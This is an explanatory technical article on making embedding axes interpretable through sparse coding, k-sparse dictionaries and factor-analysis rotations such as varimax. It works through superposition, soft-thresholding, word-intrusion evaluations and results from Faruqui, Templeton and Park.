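# Sparse coding and k-sparse autoencoders for making the axes of learned representations interpretable

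## Why single axes of a learned vector are hard to read

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a word, a text, an image or a place. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and similar things generally end up close together. An activation is the vector at one layer of a neural network while the network processes an input. Each number in a vector is a position along one axis, or dimension, and it is usually unclear what a single axis stands for. A person can see that the vectors for "river" and "lake" are close together and still not know what it means that the 47th number for "river" is high.

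Sparse coding and k-sparse autoencoders aim to make learned vectors readable by converting each one into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each nonzero number stands for one recognisable concept. Other researchers have kept the original number of axes and rotated them instead. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces this goal back to 1989, when Ritter and Kohonen extracted concepts from counts of which words occur together.

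### Reading an axis by its top words

The usual way to read an axis is to sort the whole vocabulary by its value on that axis and look at the words at the top. If they are all names of rivers, the axis is presumably about rivers. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) tried this on 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe and word2vec, two standard methods that learn word vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. For a chosen word, the paper found the axes on which that word had its largest absolute values, then listed the words with the largest absolute values on those axes.

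One of the leading GloVe axes for "mathematics" had the top words kashmir, algorithms, heat and computational. The same axis was also among the leading ones for "remote". Two of the words relate to computing and heat might relate to physics, but kashmir has no clear connection to the others. Another leading axis for "mathematics" had robes, tito, aviation, backward and dioceses. A third, with intelligence, government, foreign and security, was fairly coherent, though it is odd to find it among the leading axes for "mathematics".

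GloVe and word2vec vectors do capture meaning. Subramanian and colleagues point out that neighbouring words form coherent groups. Some directions are meaningful too. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a usable gender direction, though it doesn't run along any one axis.

### Why the axes are arbitrary

Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Put the word vectors in the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors in the rows of a matrix C. The training objective depends only on dot products between the two kinds of vector, which are the entries of WCᵀ. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, draws the consequence. Take any invertible matrix S, replace W by WS, and let C absorb the inverse:

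(WS)(C(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W S S⁻¹ Cᵀ = WCᵀ

(Zobnin writes the new context matrix as CS⁻¹, without the transpose.) The coordinates of every word have changed, but every dot product is the same, and so is the training score. For example, if a word and a context both have the vector (1, 0), their dot product is 1. Turning the axes by 45° makes both vectors roughly (0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Because both versions get the same score, the objective gives no preference to readable coordinates.

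*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that the same holds for GloVe and for the older method of latent semantic analysis, and that the equally good solutions form a family with d² free parameters for vectors of d dimensions, or 90,000 for 300 dimensions. Many of the changes from one solution to another stretch the space and so alter the cosines between words, the usual measure of similarity. Rotations (orthogonal changes of axes) preserve all distances and angles, and they account for 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 of the free parameters. One can therefore preserve every similarity and still choose almost any set of perpendicular axes.

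Penalizing the length of the vectors rules out the stretching but leaves every rotation equally good, as Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) note in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*. They obtain a unique solution by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions. But the fixed vectors can take any linearly independent values, so the resulting axes are no easier to read.

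Zobnin trained two models with the same settings on the Russian Wikipedia and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. The lists overlapped much less on the original axes than on the leading axes after he rotated both models to a common standard. A label that fits axis 47 in one model may therefore not fit axis 47 after the next training run.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes neural network layers that have a "privileged basis" from those that don't. Many layers have one because they apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Rotating the vector before that step changes the result, so the choice of axes matters, and it makes sense to call the coordinates neurons and ask what each one detects. Word embeddings have no such step, and neither does the residual stream,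 the running sum of vectors that passes through the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

Some neurons are readable. Certain neurons in image classifiers, for example, respond to curves and to little else. A neuron that responds to one concept is called monosemantic. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues found that monosemantic neurons are rare in large language models. Arbitrary axes can't explain this, because neuron axes are not arbitrary.

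### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for why single axes are hard to read. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a dog" or "in French". According to the hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with d. Because the directions overlap, reading off one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. This interference is small when only a few features are active at once.

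Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks that compressed five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstructed them using a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

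So superposition does occur in trained networks, at least in toy ones. How far it accounts for large models is harder to settle, because nobody has a list of a large model's true features to check against. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses. Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two neurons store one feature each and the representation is rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original neurons without loss. Lecomte and colleagues, cited in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found that polysemantic neurons can also arise as a by-product of noise or of sparsity penalties during training.

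### Three features in a plane

A small example separates the two problems. Take three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart. Elhage and colleagues identify this as the best arrangement in their toy setting for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. Suppose only one feature is present at a time. Here is each feature at strength 1, given first as coordinates on two perpendicular axes, the first of which lies along the first feature, and then as the amount of each feature direction it contains.

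| Feature present | Two perpendicular axes | Three spokes |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0, 1) |

On the perpendicular axes, the first coordinate is non-zero for all three features and the second for two of them. Rotating the axes can't fix this, because a feature has a single non-zero coordinate only if it lies along an axis. The spokes lie on lines that cross at 60°, whereas the axes cross at 90°, so at most one spoke can lie on an axis at a time. The best rotation therefore needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 non-zero numbers to describe the three features, while the spokes need 3. Allowing axes that aren't perpendicular helps a little, since two axes can then match two spokes, but the third spoke is still a mixture of both.

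In sparse coding, the three spokes are called atoms. Together they form a dictionary, a set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct the data. The dictionary is overcomplete because it has more atoms than the plane has dimensions. The list of weights is called the code, and it is sparse when most of the weights are exactly zero. The number of non-zero weights is the code's L0, which is always 1 in this example.

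An overcomplete dictionary always permits infinitely many codes for each point, so a method has to choose among them. The three spokes, for example, sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights doesn't move the point. The codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) therefore describe the same location. Sparse coding favors codes with few non-zero weights, in practice often through an L1 penalty on their total size.

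The example also depends on only one feature being present at a time. Shi and colleagues analyze a simple readout that takes the dot product with each spoke and sets negative results to zero. It recovers a single feature exactly, at any strength. If two features are present at strength 1, it returns the right two, but each at half its strength. If all three are present equally, they cancel and the point lands at the origin, so no method can distinguish this case from one where no features are present.

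The remedy depends on whether there are more features than dimensions. If there are not, and the only problem is that the axes do not line up with the features, it is enough to find the same number of new axes. Rotation methods do this, as does independent component analysis, which first rescales the data to equal variance in every direction (whitening) and then rotates it. These methods lose no information if they keep all the dimensions. If there are more features than dimensions, the same number of axes cannot give each feature its own, so the remedy is a larger dictionary with a sparse code. Elhage and colleagues also considered training models without superposition, which was easy in their toy networks but made them perform worse.

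Using a larger dictionary relies on a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Klindt and colleagues give the condition for recovery as roughly M > K log(N/K), where M is the number of dimensions, N the number of features and K the largest number active at once. The number of dimensions required grows with K but only slowly with N. The guarantee assumes that the feature directions are already known. In a trained network they aren't, so the method has to learn the dictionary from the same data it decodes, with only a guess at N.

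### Measuring whether an axis is readable

Looking at top words and nodding is not much of a test, so researchers use several measures, and they don't measure the same thing.

The oldest test is word intrusion, which came from research on topic models. Subramanian and colleagues took the four words with the highest values on an axis and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that axis that ranked in the top tenth on some other axis. Three paid annotators tried to spot the intruder, and the majority answer counted. They were right 22.97% of the time on the original GloVe axes and 26.08% on the original word2vec axes, only slightly better than the 20% expected from guessing.

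The test covers only the words with the highest values on an axis, so it can miss what the axis responds to at lower values. Elhage and colleagues report that many neurons in language models seem to respond to one kind of thing at their strongest activations but also respond to other things at weaker ones. Klindt and colleagues add that the test measures whether the top words belong together (specificity) but not whether the axis catches all the words it should (sensitivity). The right answer can also depend on context. Among apple, orange and android, the intruder is android if the subject is fruit and orange if it is operating systems.

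An automated interpretability score replaces the annotators with a language model. The model reads passages on which an axis is active and writes a short description of what they share. A model then uses the description to predict where the axis will be active in other passages, and the score measures how well the predictions match the axis's actual activity. This scales to millions of axes. But the score doesn't measure whether the network uses the axis. Testing that requires changing the axis's value and checking whether the output changes. Shi and colleagues also warn that directions can score highly even when training has barely moved them from their random starting points.

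Sparse probing starts with a concept that the researcher names in advance. The researcher labels texts, for example as French or not French, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from only a few coordinates. The method cannot find concepts that nobody has labeled. Success suggests that those coordinates carry the concept, but it may also come from a shortcut. In a study of chess-playing networks that Shi and colleagues describe, ordinary probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a network with random weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript. A probe can also fail when the information is present. If two rare features point in opposite directions along a single axis, a linear probe can explain at most half the variance of either, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

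Explained variance measures how well the original vectors can be reconstructed from the new description. It is 1 minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to total variance, so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Sparse codes usually lose some information, so this measure is essential for evaluating them, but it doesn't test readability. Any rotation that keeps all the dimensions scores 1, even if the resulting axes are impossible to interpret. In the plane above, the two axes and the three spokes both score 1.

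Explaining much of the variance doesn't show that a method has found the right atoms either. In an experiment reported by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained sparse autoencoders with 3,200 atoms. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an atom pointing roughly the same way (a cosine above 0.8). Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions when every feature was active equally often, so the failure depends heavily on the method.

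## Sparse coding of word vectors

### From photographs to word counts

Sparse coding comes from research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked why many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond to edges at one place and angle. They cut 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest, then looked for a set of patterns that could reproduce each patch as a weighted sum with only a few large weights.

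Their objective function added the squared reconstruction error to a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. They tried several formulas for the penalty, including the absolute value (an L1 penalty), and got similar results with each. For every patch, the program found the weights that minimized this sum with the patterns held fixed. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the sum further. After about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 patterns, which had started out random, had a definite position, angle and scale, much like the edges that the brain cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch.

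The weights had also become sparser. Olshausen and Field measured this by kurtosis, which is high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. Kurtosis was 20 with the learned patterns and 7 with random ones, so the penalty makes weights somewhat sparse even without learned patterns. They also ran the method on artificial images made from known patterns, some of which were not perpendicular to each other, and it recovered those patterns.

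The method also works with more patterns than dimensions, a case Olshausen and Field (1997) examined more closely in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied the idea to language with non-negative sparse embedding. They factorized counts of how often words occur together into a dictionary and a sparse, non-negative code for each word.

By 2015, pretrained dense word vectors such as GloVe and word2vec were widely available. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) showed how to convert such vectors into sparse codes using only the vectors themselves.

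### The objective

Put the word vectors in the columns of a matrix X. The method looks for a dictionary D, with one atom per column, and a matrix A, with one word's code per column, that minimize

‖X − DA‖² + λ‖A‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The third keeps the atoms short. Without it, doubling the length of every atom and halving every weight would halve the L1 penalty without changing the product DA or making any weight zero. Faruqui and colleagues chose τ so that the atoms had a length close to 1.

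With the dictionary fixed, finding each word's code is a convex problem, so any local minimum is a global one. Finding the codes and the dictionary together is a non-convex problem, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. Faruqui and colleagues updated both by gradient descent, working on many words in parallel.

With ordinary gradient descent, a weight tends to hover around zero without reaching it exactly. They therefore used a variant that keeps a running average of the gradient of the reconstruction error for each weight. If the absolute value of that average is at most λ, the update sets the weight to exactly zero. Otherwise, it sets the weight to a value proportional to the excess over λ.

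### Why the L1 penalty gives exact zeros

The L1 penalty produces exact zeros and is much easier to minimize than an L0 penalty, which would be the direct way to get a sparse code. Finding the best code under an L0 penalty means searching through combinations of atoms, which is NP-hard in general.

The reason is easiest to see when the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that they are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Let c = Dᵀx be the dot products of a word vector x with the atoms. These are the weights that reconstruct x best when there is no penalty. For orthonormal atoms, multiplying out the square gives

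‖x − Da‖² = ‖c − a‖² + a constant

so the total cost splits into a separate cost for each weight:

(cⱼ − aⱼ)² + λ|aⱼ|

Suppose the best aⱼ is positive. The derivative must be zero there, so −2(cⱼ − aⱼ) + λ = 0, which gives aⱼ = cⱼ − λ/2. This is positive only if cⱼ is greater than λ/2. In the same way, a negative aⱼ must equal cⱼ + λ/2, which requires cⱼ to be less than −λ/2. If cⱼ lies between these limits, the best weight can be neither positive nor negative, so it is exactly zero. In one formula:

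aⱼ = sign(cⱼ) · max(|cⱼ| − λ/2, 0)

This rule is known as soft-thresholding, and Theodoridis, Kopsinis and Slavakis (2012), in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing*, derive it in the same form. (Authors who put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error get a threshold of λ.)

If c = (0.9, 0.3, −0.1) and λ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2 and the code is (0.7, 0.1, 0). Keeping the second weight at 0.3 would add 0.12 to the objective through the penalty, and setting it to zero would add 0.09 through reconstruction error. Setting it to 0.1 adds 0.04 through each, or 0.08 in total.

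A penalty on the squares of the weights, λ‖a‖², would instead divide every weight by 1 + λ, giving about (0.64, 0.21, −0.07) here, with no zeros. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) compares the two penalties to forces that pull a weight toward zero. The force from the squared penalty weakens as the weight shrinks, so the weight never reaches zero. The L1 force is the same at every size, so it can set small weights to exactly zero, but it also shrinks large ones, which is why 0.9 became 0.7. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) reports that L1 gives denser codes or worse reconstructions than penalties closer to L0.

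An overcomplete dictionary can't be orthonormal, since 3,000 atoms can't all be perpendicular in 300 dimensions. The best value of each weight then depends on the others, so the formula no longer gives the answer in one step. A standard solution is to alternate between a small gradient step that reduces the reconstruction error and a round of soft-thresholding.

The penalty still selects sparse codes. In the earlier example of three spokes in a plane, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) describe the same point, but the absolute weights add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second. With λ = 0.4, the best code for that point is (0.8, 0, 0). Raising λ usually gives more zeros, though Mairal and colleagues show that it occasionally gives fewer when the atoms are not perpendicular.

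### Non-negative and binary codes

Faruqui and colleagues also made a version in which no weight can be negative. The usual argument for this is that people describe things by the properties they have. Someone describing a lemon will mention that it is yellow and sour, but not that it has no engine, because the list of things a lemon lacks is endless and mostly uninformative.

Negative weights also make a code harder to read. If an atom's weight can take either sign, a reader has to work out what each direction means. A word's code can also have a large positive weight on one atom and a large negative weight on a similar one, which mostly cancel out. If all weights are positive, the code only adds atoms together.

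Zeros also matter because they can show that a property doesn't apply to a word. If one axis stood for cuteness, Berend, in *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations*, would expect a high value for "kitten", a lower one for "badger" and a negative one for "zombie". It makes little sense to ask how cute "cement" or "temperature" is, so a sparse code can give them a zero on that axis, whereas a dense vector gives them a nonzero value anyway.

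The drawback of non-negativity is that an atom can no longer represent its own opposite. The point in the plane directly opposite the first spoke is −1 times that spoke, so a signed code can describe it with one weight, while a non-negative code needs two, one for each of the other spokes. On Berend's cuteness axis, "zombie" could no longer have a negative value, and its repulsiveness would need a separate atom.

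Keeping the weights nonnegative requires only a small change to the algorithm, which now sets a weight to zero whenever an update would make it negative. With orthonormal atoms, soft-thresholding then reduces to max(cⱼ − λ/2, 0). This is a ReLU applied to a dot product minus a constant, which is an ordinary neural network unit. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes the same resemblance for the signed version.

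The binary version records only whether a word uses each atom. Finding the best binary codes directly is NP-hard, and with 100,000 words and 1,000 atoms it would involve 100 million yes-or-no choices. Faruqui and colleagues instead computed the non-negative codes and changed every non-zero weight to 1. In the binary codes made from GloVe, one atom groups dress, shirt, ivory, shirts and pants, and another groups years from 1968 to 1977.

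### How sparse the codes were, and how useful

Faruqui and colleagues applied the method to four sets of vectors: GloVe, word2vec, and two sets of shorter vectors. Of the shorter sets, the Global Context vectors came from a neural network that also takes the whole document into account, and the multilingual vectors combined statistics from several languages. For each set, they required at least 90% of the weights to be zero and chose λ and the code length by how well the codes predicted human ratings of word similarity, not by how readable the codes were.

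The table describes the resulting codes and gives the average score on seven other tasks for the original vectors, the sparse codes and the binary codes. The number of non-zero weights is calculated from the code length and the share of zeros.

| Input vectors | Original length | Code length | Zeros | Non-zero weights per word | Original score | Sparse score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
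| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | about 270 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| word2vec | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | about 240 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global Context | 50 | 500 | 98% | about 10 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | about 67 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

A code that is 91% zeros still has 270 nonzero numbers out of 3,000, and the original GloVe vectors had only 300 numbers. Reading a word's whole code is therefore hardly less work than before, though each number may be more meaningful. Some words must also have much denser codes than others, because three animal words that the paper plots from the Global Context set share 102 active axes, ten times the average number for a single word.

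One of the seven tasks was to match human judgments of word similarity. The other six were classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the type of answer a question calls for, three pairs of newsgroup topics (such as baseball against hockey), and how to group the words in a three-word phrase. Sparse codes did better than the original vectors on every classification task, for all four sets of vectors. On similarity they did slightly worse for word2vec and the multilingual vectors. The average gain was 4.2 points, and 4.8 for the binary codes, which discard the size of every weight. Which atoms a word uses therefore seems to matter more for these tasks than how much of each it uses.

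These gains are weak evidence that the atoms are meaningful, because they may come from the codes' greater length. The classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model with one coefficient per input, so a code of 3,000 numbers gives it ten times as many coefficients as a vector of 300. The two sets of short vectors gained the most. Faruqui and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of making vectors sparse or binary without lengthening them, and both scored below the original vectors.

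### Testing the axes on people

Faruqui and colleagues tested the readability of the axes with word intrusion, choosing intruders by the same rule that Subramanian and colleagues later followed. In one question, the intruder was "identity" among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". They used the 25 axes with the highest variance from each of the four sets, which gave 100 questions for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse codes. Three judges answered every question.

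The three judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse codes. Each judge did better with the sparse codes. Agreement among them rose from 70% to 77%, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose only from 0.40 to 0.45.

The improvement is probably real, but 100 questions are too few to measure its size precisely. The margin of error on the 14-point gap is between 8 and 13 points either way, depending on how many of the judges' mistakes fell on the same questions. The paper pools the results from the four sets, so the result for GloVe or word2vec alone is unknown.

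The score for the original vectors is surprisingly high, because annotators in Subramanian and colleagues' test did little better than guessing on GloVe and word2vec. One possible reason is that Faruqui and colleagues tested only the axes with the highest variance. Another is that a quarter of their questions came from the multilingual vectors, whose construction singles out particular axes, which makes them less arbitrary than GloVe's. Scores from different word intrusion experiments are therefore comparable only if the axes and words were selected in the same way.

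The top words on each axis show a similar pattern. In the original Global Context vectors, one axis had *combat*, *guard*, *honor*, *bow*, *trim* and *naval*, and another had *see*, *n't*, *recommended*, *depending* and *part*. In the sparse vectors, one axis had *fracture*, *breathing*, *wound*, *tissue* and *relief*, and another had *relationships*, *connections*, *identity* and *relations*. However, a third sparse axis, with *stadium*, *belt*, *championship*, *toll*, *ride* and *coach*, was only partly about sport. Researchers have since found rotated dense vectors more readable than these sparse ones.

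Berend checked sparse axes against ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a poodle is a dog", by finding the relation most strongly associated with each axis. An axis with harden, darken, pierce, flatten and loosen matched "is a change", and one with amendment, decision, inquiry, obligation and petition matched the context of law. An axis with coal, oil, food, cotton and grain matched "located in a house", which misses their obvious theme, commodities. The list includes only five axes, and with so many relations to choose from, almost any axis will have some best match.

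### A dictionary made of words

A learned atom has no name, so someone has to look at its top words and think of one. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this step by using the vectors of actual words as atoms. The dictionary is fixed in advance, so the L1 problem is solved only for the codes. Each word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of other words' vectors, and each axis is labeled with the word that defines it.

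Templeton began with 300-dimensional vectors from fastText, another standard method, for the 30,000 most frequent words. About 11,000 of these words were lower-case nouns, verbs or adjectives from a standard English vocabulary, and 2,989 of those became atoms. In early trials, grammar leaked into all the other axes, so Templeton added 11 grammatical atoms, such as the average of all nouns and the average difference between singular and plural, and removed those directions from the word atoms.

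With the stronger of two penalties, a word had 20 non-zero weights on average, of which about nine belonged to words and the rest to grammar. Leaving out the grammar, the equation for "carbon" is:

carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + 0.09 aluminum + 0.07 greenhouse + 0.05 forestry + 0.02 sink

The equation for "carbon" mixes chemistry with topics that appear with the word in the news, such as fossil fuels, global warming and carbon sinks, so it isn't a definition. Other equations are noisier. The one for "reefs" is mostly "islands" and "rocks", but it also subtracts small amounts of "demon" and "witches".

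For the human evaluation, Templeton used the weaker penalty, which leaves about 127 non-zero weights per word, and picked the axes at random. Three paid annotators answered each word intrusion question. In one condition they also saw the axis label as a hint.

| Vectors | Correct answers | All three annotators correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fastText | 31% | 12% | 43% |
| Learned dictionary | 77% | 63% | 72% |
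| Dictionary of words | 80% | 67% | 76% |
| Dictionary of words, with label | 84% | 70% | 78% |

The second row shows results from the code that Faruqui and colleagues released, run on the same fastText vectors. With about 830 answers per condition and a much lower starting point, this is a stronger result for their method than their own experiment gave. The difference between a learned dictionary and a dictionary of words is small enough to be chance, so fixing the atoms in advance did not visibly reduce readability.

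Labels raised the score from 80% to 84%, with a p-value of 0.04. The p-value appears to treat every answer as independent, although three annotators answered each question, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The labels seem to fit their axes more often than not, since misleading labels should have lowered the score.

Some labels are still misleading. In a classifier that Templeton trained to recognize positive film reviews, the largest weights were on the axes labeled dreadful, horrible, fabulous and dull, with the expected signs. The axis labeled "shall" had a smaller positive weight. Its top words are henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof and hereby, so it tracks a formal tone. The label identifies the atom's vector exactly, but a reader may not be able to guess from it what the axis responds to.

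Templeton's undergraduate thesis, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding* (2020), provides incidental evidence on non-negativity. The method allowed negative weights, but with the stronger penalty only 16% of weights were negative. The thesis lists the five atoms with the most negative weights, and several make no sense as labels. Negative "apartheid" helps to encode common European surnames, and negative "province" helps to encode the names of celebrities. The thesis suggests that a negated word is rarely a good building block because the point opposite a word's vector is usually far from any other word.

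The thesis also tested how much the choice of atoms matters. The main method picked words that were similar to much of the vocabulary but different from each other. Picking words at random from the same 11,000 candidates gave nearly the same reconstruction error and classification accuracy. Templeton expected the random atoms to be less readable but did not test this with people.

The codes with the weaker penalty classified film reviews with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the original vectors. Converting those codes back into 300-dimensional vectors reduced accuracy to 85.1%. The codes can't contain more information about a word than the vectors they came from, so the gain must come from the longer format, which suits a linear classifier. This probably also explains much of the gain that Faruqui and colleagues found.

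The sparse codes did much worse on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The original vectors solved 88% of them, the learned sparse codes 65%, and Templeton's codes 50% with the weaker penalty and 20% with the stronger one. With the weaker penalty, converting the codes back into dense vectors restored accuracy to 83%, so the codes had kept most of the information. Comparing the codes directly is unreliable because two words with similar dense vectors can have quite different sets of atoms, and the cosine between their codes is then a poor measure of how similar the words are.

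## Rotating word vectors

Sparse coding gives each word ten times as many axes, and the longer codes score lower on analogies than the original vectors. A rotation keeps the original number of axes and preserves the cosine similarity between every pair of words. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) applies a family of rotation methods that psychologists had developed for questionnaires.

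In factor analysis, a psychologist explains people's answers to many questions with a few hidden traits, called factors. The result is a table of loadings, with a row for each question and a column for each factor. Rotating the factors doesn't change how well they fit the answers, so the psychologist can pick the rotation that is easiest to read. Park and colleagues reproduce an example with six questions about engineering.

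| Question | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared to define the problem | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Prepared to think up solutions | 0.78 | −0.39 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Prepared to implement the solution | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Finds many topics interesting | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Finds solving problems interesting | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
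| Is fascinated by engineering | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Before the rotation, all six questions load heavily on factor 1. Afterwards, factor 1 reflects skill at solving problems and factor 2 reflects interest in the subject. Park and colleagues treated a matrix of word vectors as such a table, with words in place of questions and axes in place of factors.

### Simple structure

The psychologist Louis Thurstone called a readable table of loadings a "simple structure". Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote the five rules he gave for it in 1947. Applied to words and axes, the rules require every word to be zero on at least one axis, and every axis to be zero for at least as many words as there are axes. For any two axes, several words should be zero on one but not on the other, a large share should be zero on both, and only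 a few should be non-zero on both. Thurstone rotated his factors by hand and checked the plots by eye. He recalled that the idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

In a perfect simple structure, each row has at most one non-zero entry. Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations*, prove that a rotation can achieve this only if the rows form no more groups than there are axes, with rows parallel within each group and perpendicular between groups. For 300-dimensional word vectors, the whole vocabulary would have to fall into at most 300 groups of words with identical or opposite directions, which doesn't happen in any useful embedding. When a rotation can achieve a perfect structure, all the common scoring formulas have their optimum there. Fukasaku and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed for a table that only meets Thurstone's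 looser rules, so the choice of formula matters for word vectors.

### The Crawford-Ferguson criterion

Park and colleagues used a formula that Crawford and Ferguson published in 1970. Let λᵢⱼ be the value of word i on axis j after rotation, with p words and m axes. The rotation should minimize

f = (1 − κ) · R + κ · C

where R is the sum of λᵢⱼ²λᵢₗ² over all words i and all pairs of different axes j and l, and C is the sum of λᵢⱼ²λₗⱼ² over all axes j and all pairs of different words i and l. R measures the complexity of the rows. A word with the values (1, 1) adds 2 to it, because each pair counts in both orders, and a word with the values (1.41, 0) adds nothing. R is therefore small when each word uses few axes. C measures the complexity of the columns and is small when each axis has few words with large values. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

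Varimax, which Kaiser introduced in 1958 and which is still the most popular rotation, is a special case. An orthogonal rotation doesn't change the length of any word vector, so the sum of λᵢⱼ² along each row is fixed. Write sⱼ for the sum of λᵢⱼ² down column j. Multiplying out the squares gives

R = a constant − Σλᵢⱼ⁴

C = Σsⱼ² − Σλᵢⱼ⁴

f = a constant − Σλᵢⱼ⁴ + κΣsⱼ²

Minimizing f is thus the same as maximizing Σλᵢⱼ⁴ − κΣsⱼ². With κ = 0, only the sum of fourth powers remains, and the method is called quartimax. With κ = 1/p, the expression equals p times the sum, over the axes, of the variance of the squared values. This is varimax, and *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) notes that Kaiser described it the same way. The variance is high when an axis has a few large values and many near zero.

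The term κΣsⱼ² is smallest when all axes have the same total, but equal totals alone don't make any axis sparse. A large κ gives this term most of the weight. If the axes have equal totals under every rotation, the term is constant, and *SIMPCA* (2019) shows that every κ then gives the same answer as quartimax.

Park and colleagues tried four values of κ: 0 (quartimax), 1/p (varimax), (m − 1)/(p + m − 2) (parsimax) and 1 (factor parsimony). For their vocabulary, 1/p is about 0.000003 and the parsimax value is about 0.001, although the paper prints 0.0001. They ran each version once with perpendicular axes and once with oblique axes, which can meet at other angles. The oblique versions are not strictly rotations, because they change the cosines between words.

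### The experiment

Park and colleagues trained 300-dimensional skip-gram (a version of word2vec) and GloVe vectors on the English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 306,491 words. They compared both the original and the rotated vectors with 3,000-dimensional sparse codes made using the method of Faruqui and colleagues.

Readability was measured with a version of word intrusion that needs no human judges. For each axis, the measure takes the five top words and an intruder, and divides the average cosine distance between the intruder and the top words by the average cosine distance among the top words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from each other.

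| Vectors | Ratio, skip-gram | Ratio, GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Sparse codes | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Non-negative sparse codes | 1.081 | 1.074 |
| Quartimax, perpendicular axes | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax, perpendicular axes | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax, perpendicular axes | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Factor parsimony, perpendicular axes | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| Varimax, oblique axes | 1.398 | 1.222 |

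Perpendicular axes did better than oblique ones at every value of κ. Factor parsimony, which has the largest κ, was the worst of the four, and its oblique version did worse than the original vectors.

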